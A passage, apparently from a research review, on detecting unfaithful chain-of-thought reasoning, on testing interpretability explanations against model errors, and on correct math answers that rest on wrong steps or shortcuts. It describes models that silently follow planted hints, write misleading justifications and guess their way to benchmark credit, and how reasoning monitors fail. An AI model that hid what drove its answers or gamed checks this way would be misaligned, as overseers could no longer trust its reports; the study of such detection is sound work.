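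The last row serves only as a benchmark, because it needs an answer key. Flagging every wrong answer catches 69% of the unfaithful responses and clears 71% of the faithful ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.70 without examining any reasoning. Among only right answers or only wrong ones, the rule can't separate faithful from unfaithful responses, because it treats them all alike. A detector can therefore score respectably on a mixed sample just by recognising answers that are likely to be wrong, and only the judge clearly beat this rule.

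On wrong answers, none of the lower-compute detectors differed significantly from chance. The 95% interval for step removal runs from 0.462 to 0.598, so it may still have a modest ability to detect unfaithful reasoning. The drop in performance from right to wrong answers is statistically significant for step removal and prefix instability but not for the entailment check. Most of the entailment check's success on right answers comes from response length. Longer responses contain more unsupported steps, and counting all the steps scored 0.622, almost the same as the entailment check.

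The judge's figures cover all 1,303 responses, while the figures for the detectors that need less compute cover 633 responses from Llama and Qwen. On those 633, the judge scored 0.832 on right answers and 0.635 on wrong ones. The gap was small in algebra, where the judge scored 0.905 on right answers and 0.880 on wrong ones, but larger in logic, where its score fell from 0.799 to 0.624. A wrong step in algebra may be easier to trace to the final answer than a wrong inference about a paragraph of text.

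A judge's instructions also matter. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looked for errors in each step with one that assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain. The faithfulness judge had the higher F1 score in 14 of 16 combinations of model and domain. Looking for errors is a poor substitute for assessing faithfulness because reasoning that contains an honest mistake is still faithful. Angdembay and colleagues tried only one prompt and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do considerably better on wrong answers.

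A detector's success on right answers is not evidence that it will work on wrong ones. A team that validated step removal only on right answers, and reversed its scale, would have measured an AUROC of 0.667. If the team then used it to investigate the model's mistakes, it would be relying on a detector with no demonstrated ability on wrong answers.

People often read a model's written reasoning to investigate its mistakes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that involve chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% make a central claim that depends on the written reasoning being faithful. One of their examples is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its chain of thought. In FaithCoT-Bench, nearly half the chains of thought behind wrong answers are unfaithful, so such a diagnosis would often start from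 a misleading account.

### Why step removal points the wrong way

Step removal is meant to give faithful responses higher scores. Read that way, it has an AUROC of 0.349 on all responses and 0.333 on right answers, both worse than the 0.5 expected from chance. Among right answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful responses and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Among wrong answers, the averages were close together, at 0.371 for faithful responses and 0.397 for unfaithful ones.

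Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that a model that solved the problem can recover its answer without the deleted step. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 by writing 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 60 + 42 = 102. If someone deletes the middle line, a model that can multiply will still answer 102 with nearly the same confidence, so the detector treats the reasoning as unfaithful. A model that justified an answer it could not derive has little except the text to support that answer, so a deletion can change its confidence a lot. When the answer is wrong, the model probably can't rederive it reliably in either case, which may be why the averages are so close.

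The idea behind the detector comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Tamera Lanham and colleagues, 2023). If a model gives the same answer after its chain of thought is shortened or a mistake is inserted into it, the model may have settled on that answer before writing the reasoning. But the answer can also stay the same because the problem is easy for the model.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, independently support this explanation. They corrupted one step in a model's solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems that Gemma 2 9B usually solves, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. On the harder BIG-Bench Hard tasks, 40.9% did. They used different kinds of edit on the two sets, but when they changed only numbers in both, the error still carried through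 16 times as often on the hard set's multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K. They tested only problems that the model had originally solved, which is a reasonable filter for a test that alters the reasoning.

A related measure has the same fault. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, blocked a model's access to its chain of thought and measured how far its answer probabilities shifted. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet Qwen had the smaller shift. The comparison covers only two models, so it shows that the measure can mislead but not how often.

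Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva reached a similar result in a broader 2026 evaluation, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. According to Angdembay and colleagues, the three built cases where the true source of the answer was known and found that detectors that alter the chain of thought scored below chance.

Comparisons of whole models had already shown a link between faithfulness scores and accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had also used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness, since the model apparently didn't need the reasoning. The questions that Tutek and colleagues kept for their unlearning test are exactly the ones that count as unfaithful by this measure. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham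 and Marasović, 2024) applied the measure to three families of open models on multiple-choice tests.

Some small models scored as highly unfaithful because they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question, so their answers matched with and without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each model's score by how often it chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. Before the correction, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the scores. Afterwards it explained 74%, with more accurate models scoring as less faithful, so the corrected scores largely reflected accuracy.

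This seems to contradict FaithCoT-Bench, where human readers found more unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers. Both results can hold if the measure mainly detects whether a model could have reached its answer without its written steps. A capable model often can, but that is no reason to think its account of those steps is false.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

If the text contains too little evidence of unfaithful reasoning, the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) might contain more. Angdembay and colleagues fed finished responses from Llama and Qwen back into the same models and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect patterns in those activations. They trained one set of probes to separate faithful from unfaithful responses among wrong answers, and another set to do the same among right answers.

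On wrong answers, a probe on Llama reached an AUROC of 0.67 on held-out responses, while the result for Qwen's probe was not significant. On right answers, Qwen's probe reached a significant AUROC of 0.701. Llama's AUROC was nominally higher but not significant, with only 26 unfaithful training examples.

Probes did not transfer between right and wrong answers. Those trained on right answers and tested on wrong ones averaged 0.53 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen, and the reverse gave 0.52 and 0.57. None of these scores was significantly above chance. Unfaithful errors and rationalised right answers may be different phenomena inside the model, but the samples are too small for these results to establish that. A probe validated on right answers still needs a separate test on wrong ones, as the simpler detectors do.

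Human labels are scarce, so researchers often manufacture unfaithful examples. One method is to tell a model the right answer and instruct it to write a convincing derivation, then compare it with solutions the model found itself. Angdembay and colleagues found that probes could separate the two in all seven open models they tried. But the probes did not transfer to human-labelled responses, whether the answers were right or wrong. The probes for Llama averaged 0.431 on wrong answers, which is below chance, and 0.557 on right answers, which was not significant. A detector can therefore do well on instructed rationalisations and still fail on unfaithful reasoning that models produce without being told to.

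A less artificial method worked better. The researchers took problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was correct. They kept the responses that switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. Llama probes trained on these examples averaged 0.616 on wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench, which was significant. The probes did not transfer to right answers, even though every hinted example ended in one, and the researchers have no firm explanation. Qwen's probes transferred to wrong answers only when the hinted examples came from logic questions instead of mathematics. Detectors often perform worse in new settings. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) reported losses of at least 0.15 AUROC across new domains, models or languages.

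More elaborate use of activations can give higher scores. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tracked how activations change across a model's layers and over the course of a response. Their detector's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on faithful responses and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, averaged about 0.74 across five datasets. They did not report results separately for right and wrong answers on the four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench, so some of the detector's success could come from recognising wrong answers.

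The fifth dataset, BonaFide, comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Each question includes a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the dataset keeps only responses that follow the hint. A response counts as faithful if it admits relying on the hint. The detector's balanced accuracy was 0.852 with Qwen activations and 0.884 with Llama activations, so unfaithful reasoning can be detected in some settings when the answer is wrong. However, an undisclosed hint is a narrower target than the many faults in FaithCoT-Bench, and most mistakes have no planted cause. BonaFide also excludes right answers, so a detector validated only on this dataset would be untested on them.

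### Whether annotators were influenced by the answer

The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench may have known which answers were right and judged the reasoning behind wrong ones more harshly. Their instructions were to ignore correctness, but that is hard to do, and the four-way label combines correctness with faithfulness. If so, the concentration of unfaithful reasoning on wrong answers would partly reflect the experts' bias rather than the models' behaviour. Angdembay and colleagues accept that this objection is plausible and offer two replies.

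They first repeated the analysis with a separate label in the data that records only whether a response is faithful. The detectors showed the same pattern, and 261 of the 382 responses labeled unfaithful (68%) had wrong answers. This rules out a quirk of the four-way code as the explanation, but it does little to rule out bias, because the same experts supplied both labels and the two agree in 95.7% of cases.

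Their other reply uses the hinted examples, whose labels come from the experiment rather than from annotators. All of these examples end in right answers, so correctness can't influence the labels. Step removal still tended to score faithful examples lower than unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the annotators didn't create the reversal, although the faithful examples all came from problems the model had solved unaided, where the explanation above predicts low scores. But because the set contains no wrong answers, it can't show whether unfaithful reasoning is more common when the answer is wrong, or whether detectors work worse in those cases.

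The hint-based labels also have flaws. When the researchers gave Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the switches to the right answer may have been luck. Zaman and Srivastava also argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that were flagged as unfaithful for omitting the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

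Labelling bias could explain part of the detectors' poor results. If the experts labelled some honest mistakes as unfaithful because the answer was wrong, the labels for wrong answers would contain more errors, and every detector would score lower on that group. Those labels can't be entirely random, since the judge and the Llama probe both performed above chance on them. We don't know how much of the judge's fall from 0.830 to 0.679 comes from the labels. New annotators could relabel a sample without seeing the answer key, much as Jain hid the outcomes of coding runs from his automated auditor. On easy questions, though, they would often work out the right answer themselves.

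## Explaining model internals from examples the model gets right

In FaithCoT-Bench, probes trained on right answers failed to transfer to wrong ones. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, runs a similar risk because researchers often study only tasks or prompts that the model gets right. They do this because a right answer gives them a baseline when they change part of the model's activity to see how the answer responds. Tests that alter a chain of thought use right answers for the same practical reason.

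### An interchange intervention, step by step

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca follows an instruction to say "Yes" only if a price is within a given range. They proposed that Alpaca makes two checks, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and says "Yes" if both pass.

An interchange intervention tests such a proposal by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the range is 1.30 to 8.55 dollars.

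1. The model runs on a price of 9.50, which passes the lower check and fails the upper one. It answers No.
2. The model runs on a price of 0.50, which fails the lower check and passes the upper one. It answers No again.
3. The researchers rerun it on 9.50, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the result of the upper check with those from the 0.50 run.
4. If the proposal is right, both checks now pass and the answer changes to Yes.

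The model doesn't answer Yes to either price without the swap, so a Yes after the swap is good evidence that the swapped activations hold the result of the upper check. Wu and colleagues used a trained search to find the activations to swap. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts.

Wrong answers make the result hard to interpret. If Alpaca had output Yes for 9.50 before the swap, a Yes after it would count as a success even if the swap had no effect. If it had output Yes for 0.50, the researchers would not know which check had gone wrong, or whether the copied activations held the right result.

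### Which prompts researchers keep

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes tests that use interchange interventions. These tests explicitly exclude every example where the model gives a wrong output for the base input or for any input whose activations are copied. One test concerns carrying in addition. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, solves 65% of the benchmark's addition problems. If the two inputs in a pair were equally hard and the errors independent, only 42% of pairs would pass the filter.

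The other part of the benchmark concerns circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components that are meant to be enough to produce a behaviour. This part does include examples the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in six combinations of model and task, the model was wrong on 4.9% to 41.1% of the examples available for finding circuits.

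*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer answers correctly, then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. This works only if the model answered correctly before the noise was added, so the average traces come from 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL already got right.

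The best-known circuit came from a task that GPT-2 small almost always gets right. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. The heads find the names, discard the repeated one and copy the one that remains. Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over all the prompts they generated, including those the model got wrong, but it preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, so excluding its errors would have made almost no difference.

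### Whether errors share the mechanism

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation on wrong answers. The two-check algorithm scored 0.86 on all inputs, 0.88 on inputs that Alpaca got right, and 0.71 on 1,000 inputs that it got wrong. Each figure is the best score at any location in the network. On the wrong inputs, the pattern of scores across layers and word positions had a correlation of 0.84 with the original pattern. They concluded that Alpaca seems to use the same mechanism in both cases and may narrowly miss the right output when it errs. If so, studying only inputs the model gets right does little harm, because the mechanism found there also produces the errors.

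The overall score is a poor measure of the drop on wrong answers. Alpaca's error rate is 15%, so by Pan and Pan's formula a 17-point drop on wrong answers produces a selection gap of only about 2.6 points, close to the 2 points measured.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than the correlation suggests. Wu and colleagues tested two other algorithms, which scored 0.70 and 0.72 on all inputs, and rejected both as inaccurate. The two-check algorithm's 0.71 on wrong inputs is therefore modest support for it, although random directions score only about 0.50 on all inputs. The correlation shows that swaps work best in similar places, but not that the same computation happens there. The two-check algorithm also solves the task perfectly, so something outside it must cause each mistake.

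The wrong inputs were probably also among the easier ones to explain. Wu and colleagues had already limited the width of the price range to between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors outside those values. They justified this by saying "we need behavior to explain", although errors are also behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues summarise studies of arithmetic that give mixed evidence on whether explanations of a model's correct answers also explain its errors. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues linked wrong answers to weaker support for the right answer from the model's usual heuristics, so these errors resemble near misses. Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models accept incorrect solutions because they often check whether the stated numbers agree with each other rather than whether the calculation is right. An explanation of how a model calculates would not reveal that fault.

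### Testing circuits on the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They used Wang and colleagues' circuit and three that automated methods had found. They ran GPT-2 small on the name task, then ran each circuit by replacing the activity of the heads or connections outside it with average activity. They then compared the name the circuit chose with the name the full model chose.

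| Circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task offers only two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error must give the right answer. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore solved 84.8% of the prompts that the full model got wrong. It performs the task better than the model does, so it describes the model poorly on those prompts. It would still agree with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, because the model made only 884 errors in 100,000.

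Models often make errors by a narrow margin, and a small difference between circuit and model can then change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had reached by a similar margin. This barely reduced the gap in agreement for Wang and colleagues' circuit, which matched the model on 94.9% of these right answers and 14.8% of the errors. On hard science questions, it removed the gap in at least one case. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers, but on only 46.7% of those with a narrow margin and 54.9% of errors.

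Including errors when searching for a circuit doesn't solve the problem either. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the science questions used to find one circuit, but the circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate test on the name task, giving errors half the weight in the search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

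Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding back attention heads that Wang and colleagues' circuit omits. They selected 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

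The researchers then traced the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives someone a bone, and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The original circuit contains heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. Information about the object can weaken that effect when it reaches these heads through components outside the circuit. Copying the altered signal into the original circuit alone reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the researchers substituted information from a prompt in which "snack" replaced the object, 107 answers became correct.

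On this task, the model's errors involve many of the same components as its right answers, as Wu and colleagues' reading would suggest. But the errors are partly caused by components that an explanation of the right answers left out. Even the larger circuit fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors, and the traces cover only one task in one small model.

Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm does not use the object, but two other studies also found that it matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differed most from the model's. For the name task, the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. They did not select prompts by whether the model was right, so their test can also expose a circuit that misrepresents the model's successes. A circuit for choosing a later year did much better, and its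 top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small failed 42 of 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but only 19 of 255 others. They counted any first word except the right name as a failure, so their overall accuracy of 79.7% isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. One internal feature, which an automatic labelling tool had associated with cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Removing it did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. Comparing failures with successes can therefore suggest a false explanation, so the explanation needs to be tested with an intervention.

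### Breaking a correct run

Researchers who have only correct runs can create errors by damaging the model, but those errors may differ from the ones it makes naturally. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that had to choose actions from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose one that was not on the list, often involving a plausible search box that the page didn't have. When the researchers amplified one component during a valid action, the agent produced an invalid one, but it was a malformed string of letters and zeros with no apparent purpose.

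Adjusting sets of components corrected at most 8.9% of the natural errors. A simple probe predicted the errors before the agent began to write, with an AUROC of 0.80. Pushing the activations along a direction from a probe corrected 85% of errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions. Much of that benefit disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Aghzal and colleagues had a useful way to predict and reduce the errors in one format, but only a partial explanation of them.

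They also could not easily build the matched pairs that interchange interventions need. When they removed the agent's chosen valid action from the list, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the rest of the run then diverged. This difficulty is a fair reason to begin with simple tasks that a model can do. An explanation from such tasks supports a claim about how the model succeeds on prompts like those studied, but using it to diagnose or predict mistakes requires evidence from mistakes.

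### Scoring an explanation against the model's answers

An explanation of a model should match what the model does, even when the model is wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a set of axioms. One axiom requires that if researchers replace a component of the network with the corresponding step of their explanation, the output stays the same with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated error rate. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct answers, so they don't need to discard cases the model gets wrong.

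An explanation can have a small ε and still fail to reproduce any of the model's errors if the model rarely makes them. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

Average scores can also lead researchers to the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. For three of the four tasks, they defined that behaviour as the model's own answers, including its mistakes.

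### Publishing only the cases that worked

A correctness filter, which keeps only prompts the model answers correctly, is different from publishing only the prompts on which an interpretability method gave a clear result. Suppose a researcher studies 100 prompts that a model answers correctly, finds a convincing mechanism for 30 and publishes five. The correctness filter limits the explanation to the model's successes, while publishing only those five hides the 70 prompts on which the method failed. Reporting how many prompts the researcher tried would reveal those 70, but adding prompts the model got wrong would not.

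Wu and colleagues openly made a fairly mild choice of this kind. They ran each experiment from three random starting points and reported the best score, because their search can get stuck before it finds the best match. This is a reasonable way to test whether a match exists, but it overstates what a single run would usually find. They also guarded against matches that arise by chance. The same search found matches scoring as high as 69% in an untrained network, but the scores fell to 0% when they changed the prompts in ways that Alpaca's matches had survived.

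Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their analysis on five randomly generated sets of prompts. The model failed at least 75% of the keys prompts in every set, but the cryptographic-keys feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one. If they had published only that set and omitted the test in which they removed the feature, readers would have had no way to know that the striking explanation was wrong.

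## Correct answers in mathematics that rest on wrong steps

In mathematics, an expert can check each written step of a solution without looking inside the model, so researchers can directly measure how often a correct answer rests on invalid steps. This doesn't establish whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20 at the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday, and closes on the other days. He sells 65 crates in total, 55 short of his target. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes the following solution to this problem by a language model.

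1. Start with 120 crates and subtract 20, 15, 12 and 18.
2. Simplify this to 120 − 55 = 65.
3. Sam sold only 65 crates, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55.

The sales add up to 65, not 55, so line 2 should read 120 − 65 = 55. Line 2 calculates the shortfall, but line 3 treats its result as the number of crates sold. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer is right, and a grader who compares only final answers gives this solution full marks. With a target of 130 crates, the same mistakes would still give 55, but the right answer would be 65.

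### How training affects the rate

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision with process supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Both methods started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, whether or not the steps were correct. For process supervision, it trained on step-by-step solutions written by people.

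The researchers then had people check the steps for 200 problems that each trained model had answered correctly. The raters saw a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that gave incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
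| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Outcome, with reranking | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Process, with reranking | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The low end of each range counts only solutions that both raters marked as flawed, and the high end counts those that either rater marked. The ranges overlap, so the exact differences are uncertain. If we take the averages at face value, the first two models differ by only 1.2 points in accuracy, but the outcome-trained model reached the right answer by sound steps on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the process-trained model.

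In reranking, a reward model trained to score solutions helps choose among the 96 attempts. The reward model in the last row was trained on human labels for individual steps. One trained only on final answers did almost as well, with a rate of 4.4%. Its ratings of steps agreed more often with the human labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps may be more likely to lead to a good outcome.

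*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) in responses with right answers were wrong. Training that scores a response as a whole rewards these steps along with the correct ones. In responses with wrong answers, about half the steps were correct but received the same penalty as the wrong steps.

### Why the rate rises with difficulty

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often correct answers rest on wrong steps in harder problems. Working at Alibaba, they built a dataset of 3,400 solutions to test whether models, including process reward models, can find the earliest wrong step. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the researchers chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

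Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution and looked for the earliest error. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts, stopping once three gave the same verdict. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions in all.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
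| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competitions | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. The rate on GSM8K was lower than any that Uesato and colleagues found without reranking, but the two studies used different models, and requiring three experts to agree removed many doubtful cases. Including the discarded solutions could have raised or lowered the rates.

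The extra length of the olympiad solutions explains little of the rise. Solutions averaged about five steps on GSM8K and eight or nine on the olympiad sets. If each step were as likely to be wrong as on GSM8K, about 6% of the right answers on Omni-MATH would contain a wrong step, but 52% did.

A better explanation is that sound solutions become scarce on hard problems while lucky ones do not. Let s be the chance that a model reasons soundly (and so gets the right answer), and g the chance that a flawed attempt reaches the right answer anyway. Then

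flawed share of right answers = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

Suppose that flawed solutions reach the right answer 10% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 90 of 100 easy problems, it gets those 90 right and one of the other 10, so only one of its 91 right answers rests on flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly on 10 of 100 hard problems, it gets those 10 right and nine of the other 90, so nine of its 19 right answers, or 47%, rest on flawed reasoning. The share rises even though flawed solutions are no more likely to reach the right answer. Accuracy is therefore weakest as evidence of sound reasoning on the hardest problems, where people most want to know whether a model can reason.

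The value of g also depends on the form of the answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that replaced the required derivation with a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search. They found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a physics benchmark. Both sets of questions are very hard. They suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula.

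Repeated attempts give a model more chances to reach a right answer through wrong steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-Math-72B make many attempts at problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. They compared the share of problems where at least one attempt was correct with the share where the attempt picked by a reward model was correct. The first share was much higher when a program checked the answers, but the gap shrank when people also checked the reasoning.

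### Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026

ProcessBench's solutions come from 2024 models, and newer models reason for much longer before answering. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, tested several newer models on 2025 competition problems with final answers. Judges then decided whether each solution with the right answer was also a valid proof. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their countries' selection for it. Requiring a valid proof cut the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two had similar scores on final answers alone.

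In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models gave 154 right answers out of 237, and 24 of those 154 solutions (15.6%) contained a false step. The labels come from physicists, who read 174 of the solutions, and from a separate debate between two language models about all of them. The lead author settled disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

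Ren and colleagues measured shortcuts instead of wrong steps. They had a panel of language models review 3,528 solutions to contest and Humanity's Last Exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among correct answers, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. The share was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

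A shortcut can be valid. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the numbers around there, and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so finding these six proves the answer is right.

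Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had cleared. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions use a shortcut. This is probably true of correct answers from most of the newer models, so the true rates for those models could be lower than the reported ones.

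Shortcuts contribute to benchmark scores. When Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so correct answers that used shortcuts accounted for 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost.

The rate of flawed right answers has probably fallen on problems of a given difficulty, but the evidence is indirect. The 15.6% in physics is well below ProcessBench's 51.8% on Omni-MATH, but the two figures cover different subjects and use different rules for what counts as an error. Ren and colleagues' comparison of successive versions on the same problems is more direct. The share of solutions with a shortcut fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.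 For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. These figures include wrong answers as well as right ones. The formula above also predicts a lower rate on old problems, since better models solve more of them soundly. It predicts a high rate again on any new benchmark that those models find hard.

### Whether the wrong steps matter

Some wrong steps have no effect on the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. If most flagged steps are like this, the rates above exaggerate the problem.

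Yeadon and colleagues sorted their 24 right answers that contained errors by where the error occurred. Eight errors were in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or in a step that it later repaired. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra too small to change the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of these was in a question about whether a mute on a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because it had reasoned that the amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity. The answer was right only because the frequency also goes down. If only these two cases are counted, the rate among right answers is 1.3% instead of 15.6%.

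The annotators in other studies worked under different rules.

| Study | What annotators counted as a flaw | What they could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Any step with incorrect information, or that the model would have to undo | No stated exception |
| Zheng and colleagues | Errors in calculation, logic or concepts, and missing justification that affects validity | No stated exception |
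| Wang and colleagues | Skipped steps and errors in logic, calculation or concepts | Minor errors that do not affect the answer |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Anything that makes the proof invalid | A defined level of omissions and small mistakes |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false claim, even one made while exploring | Abandoned approaches and missing justification |

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) has one of the strictest rules for grading solutions. It instructs an LLM judge to mark a solution as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, and lists skipped steps among the flaws.

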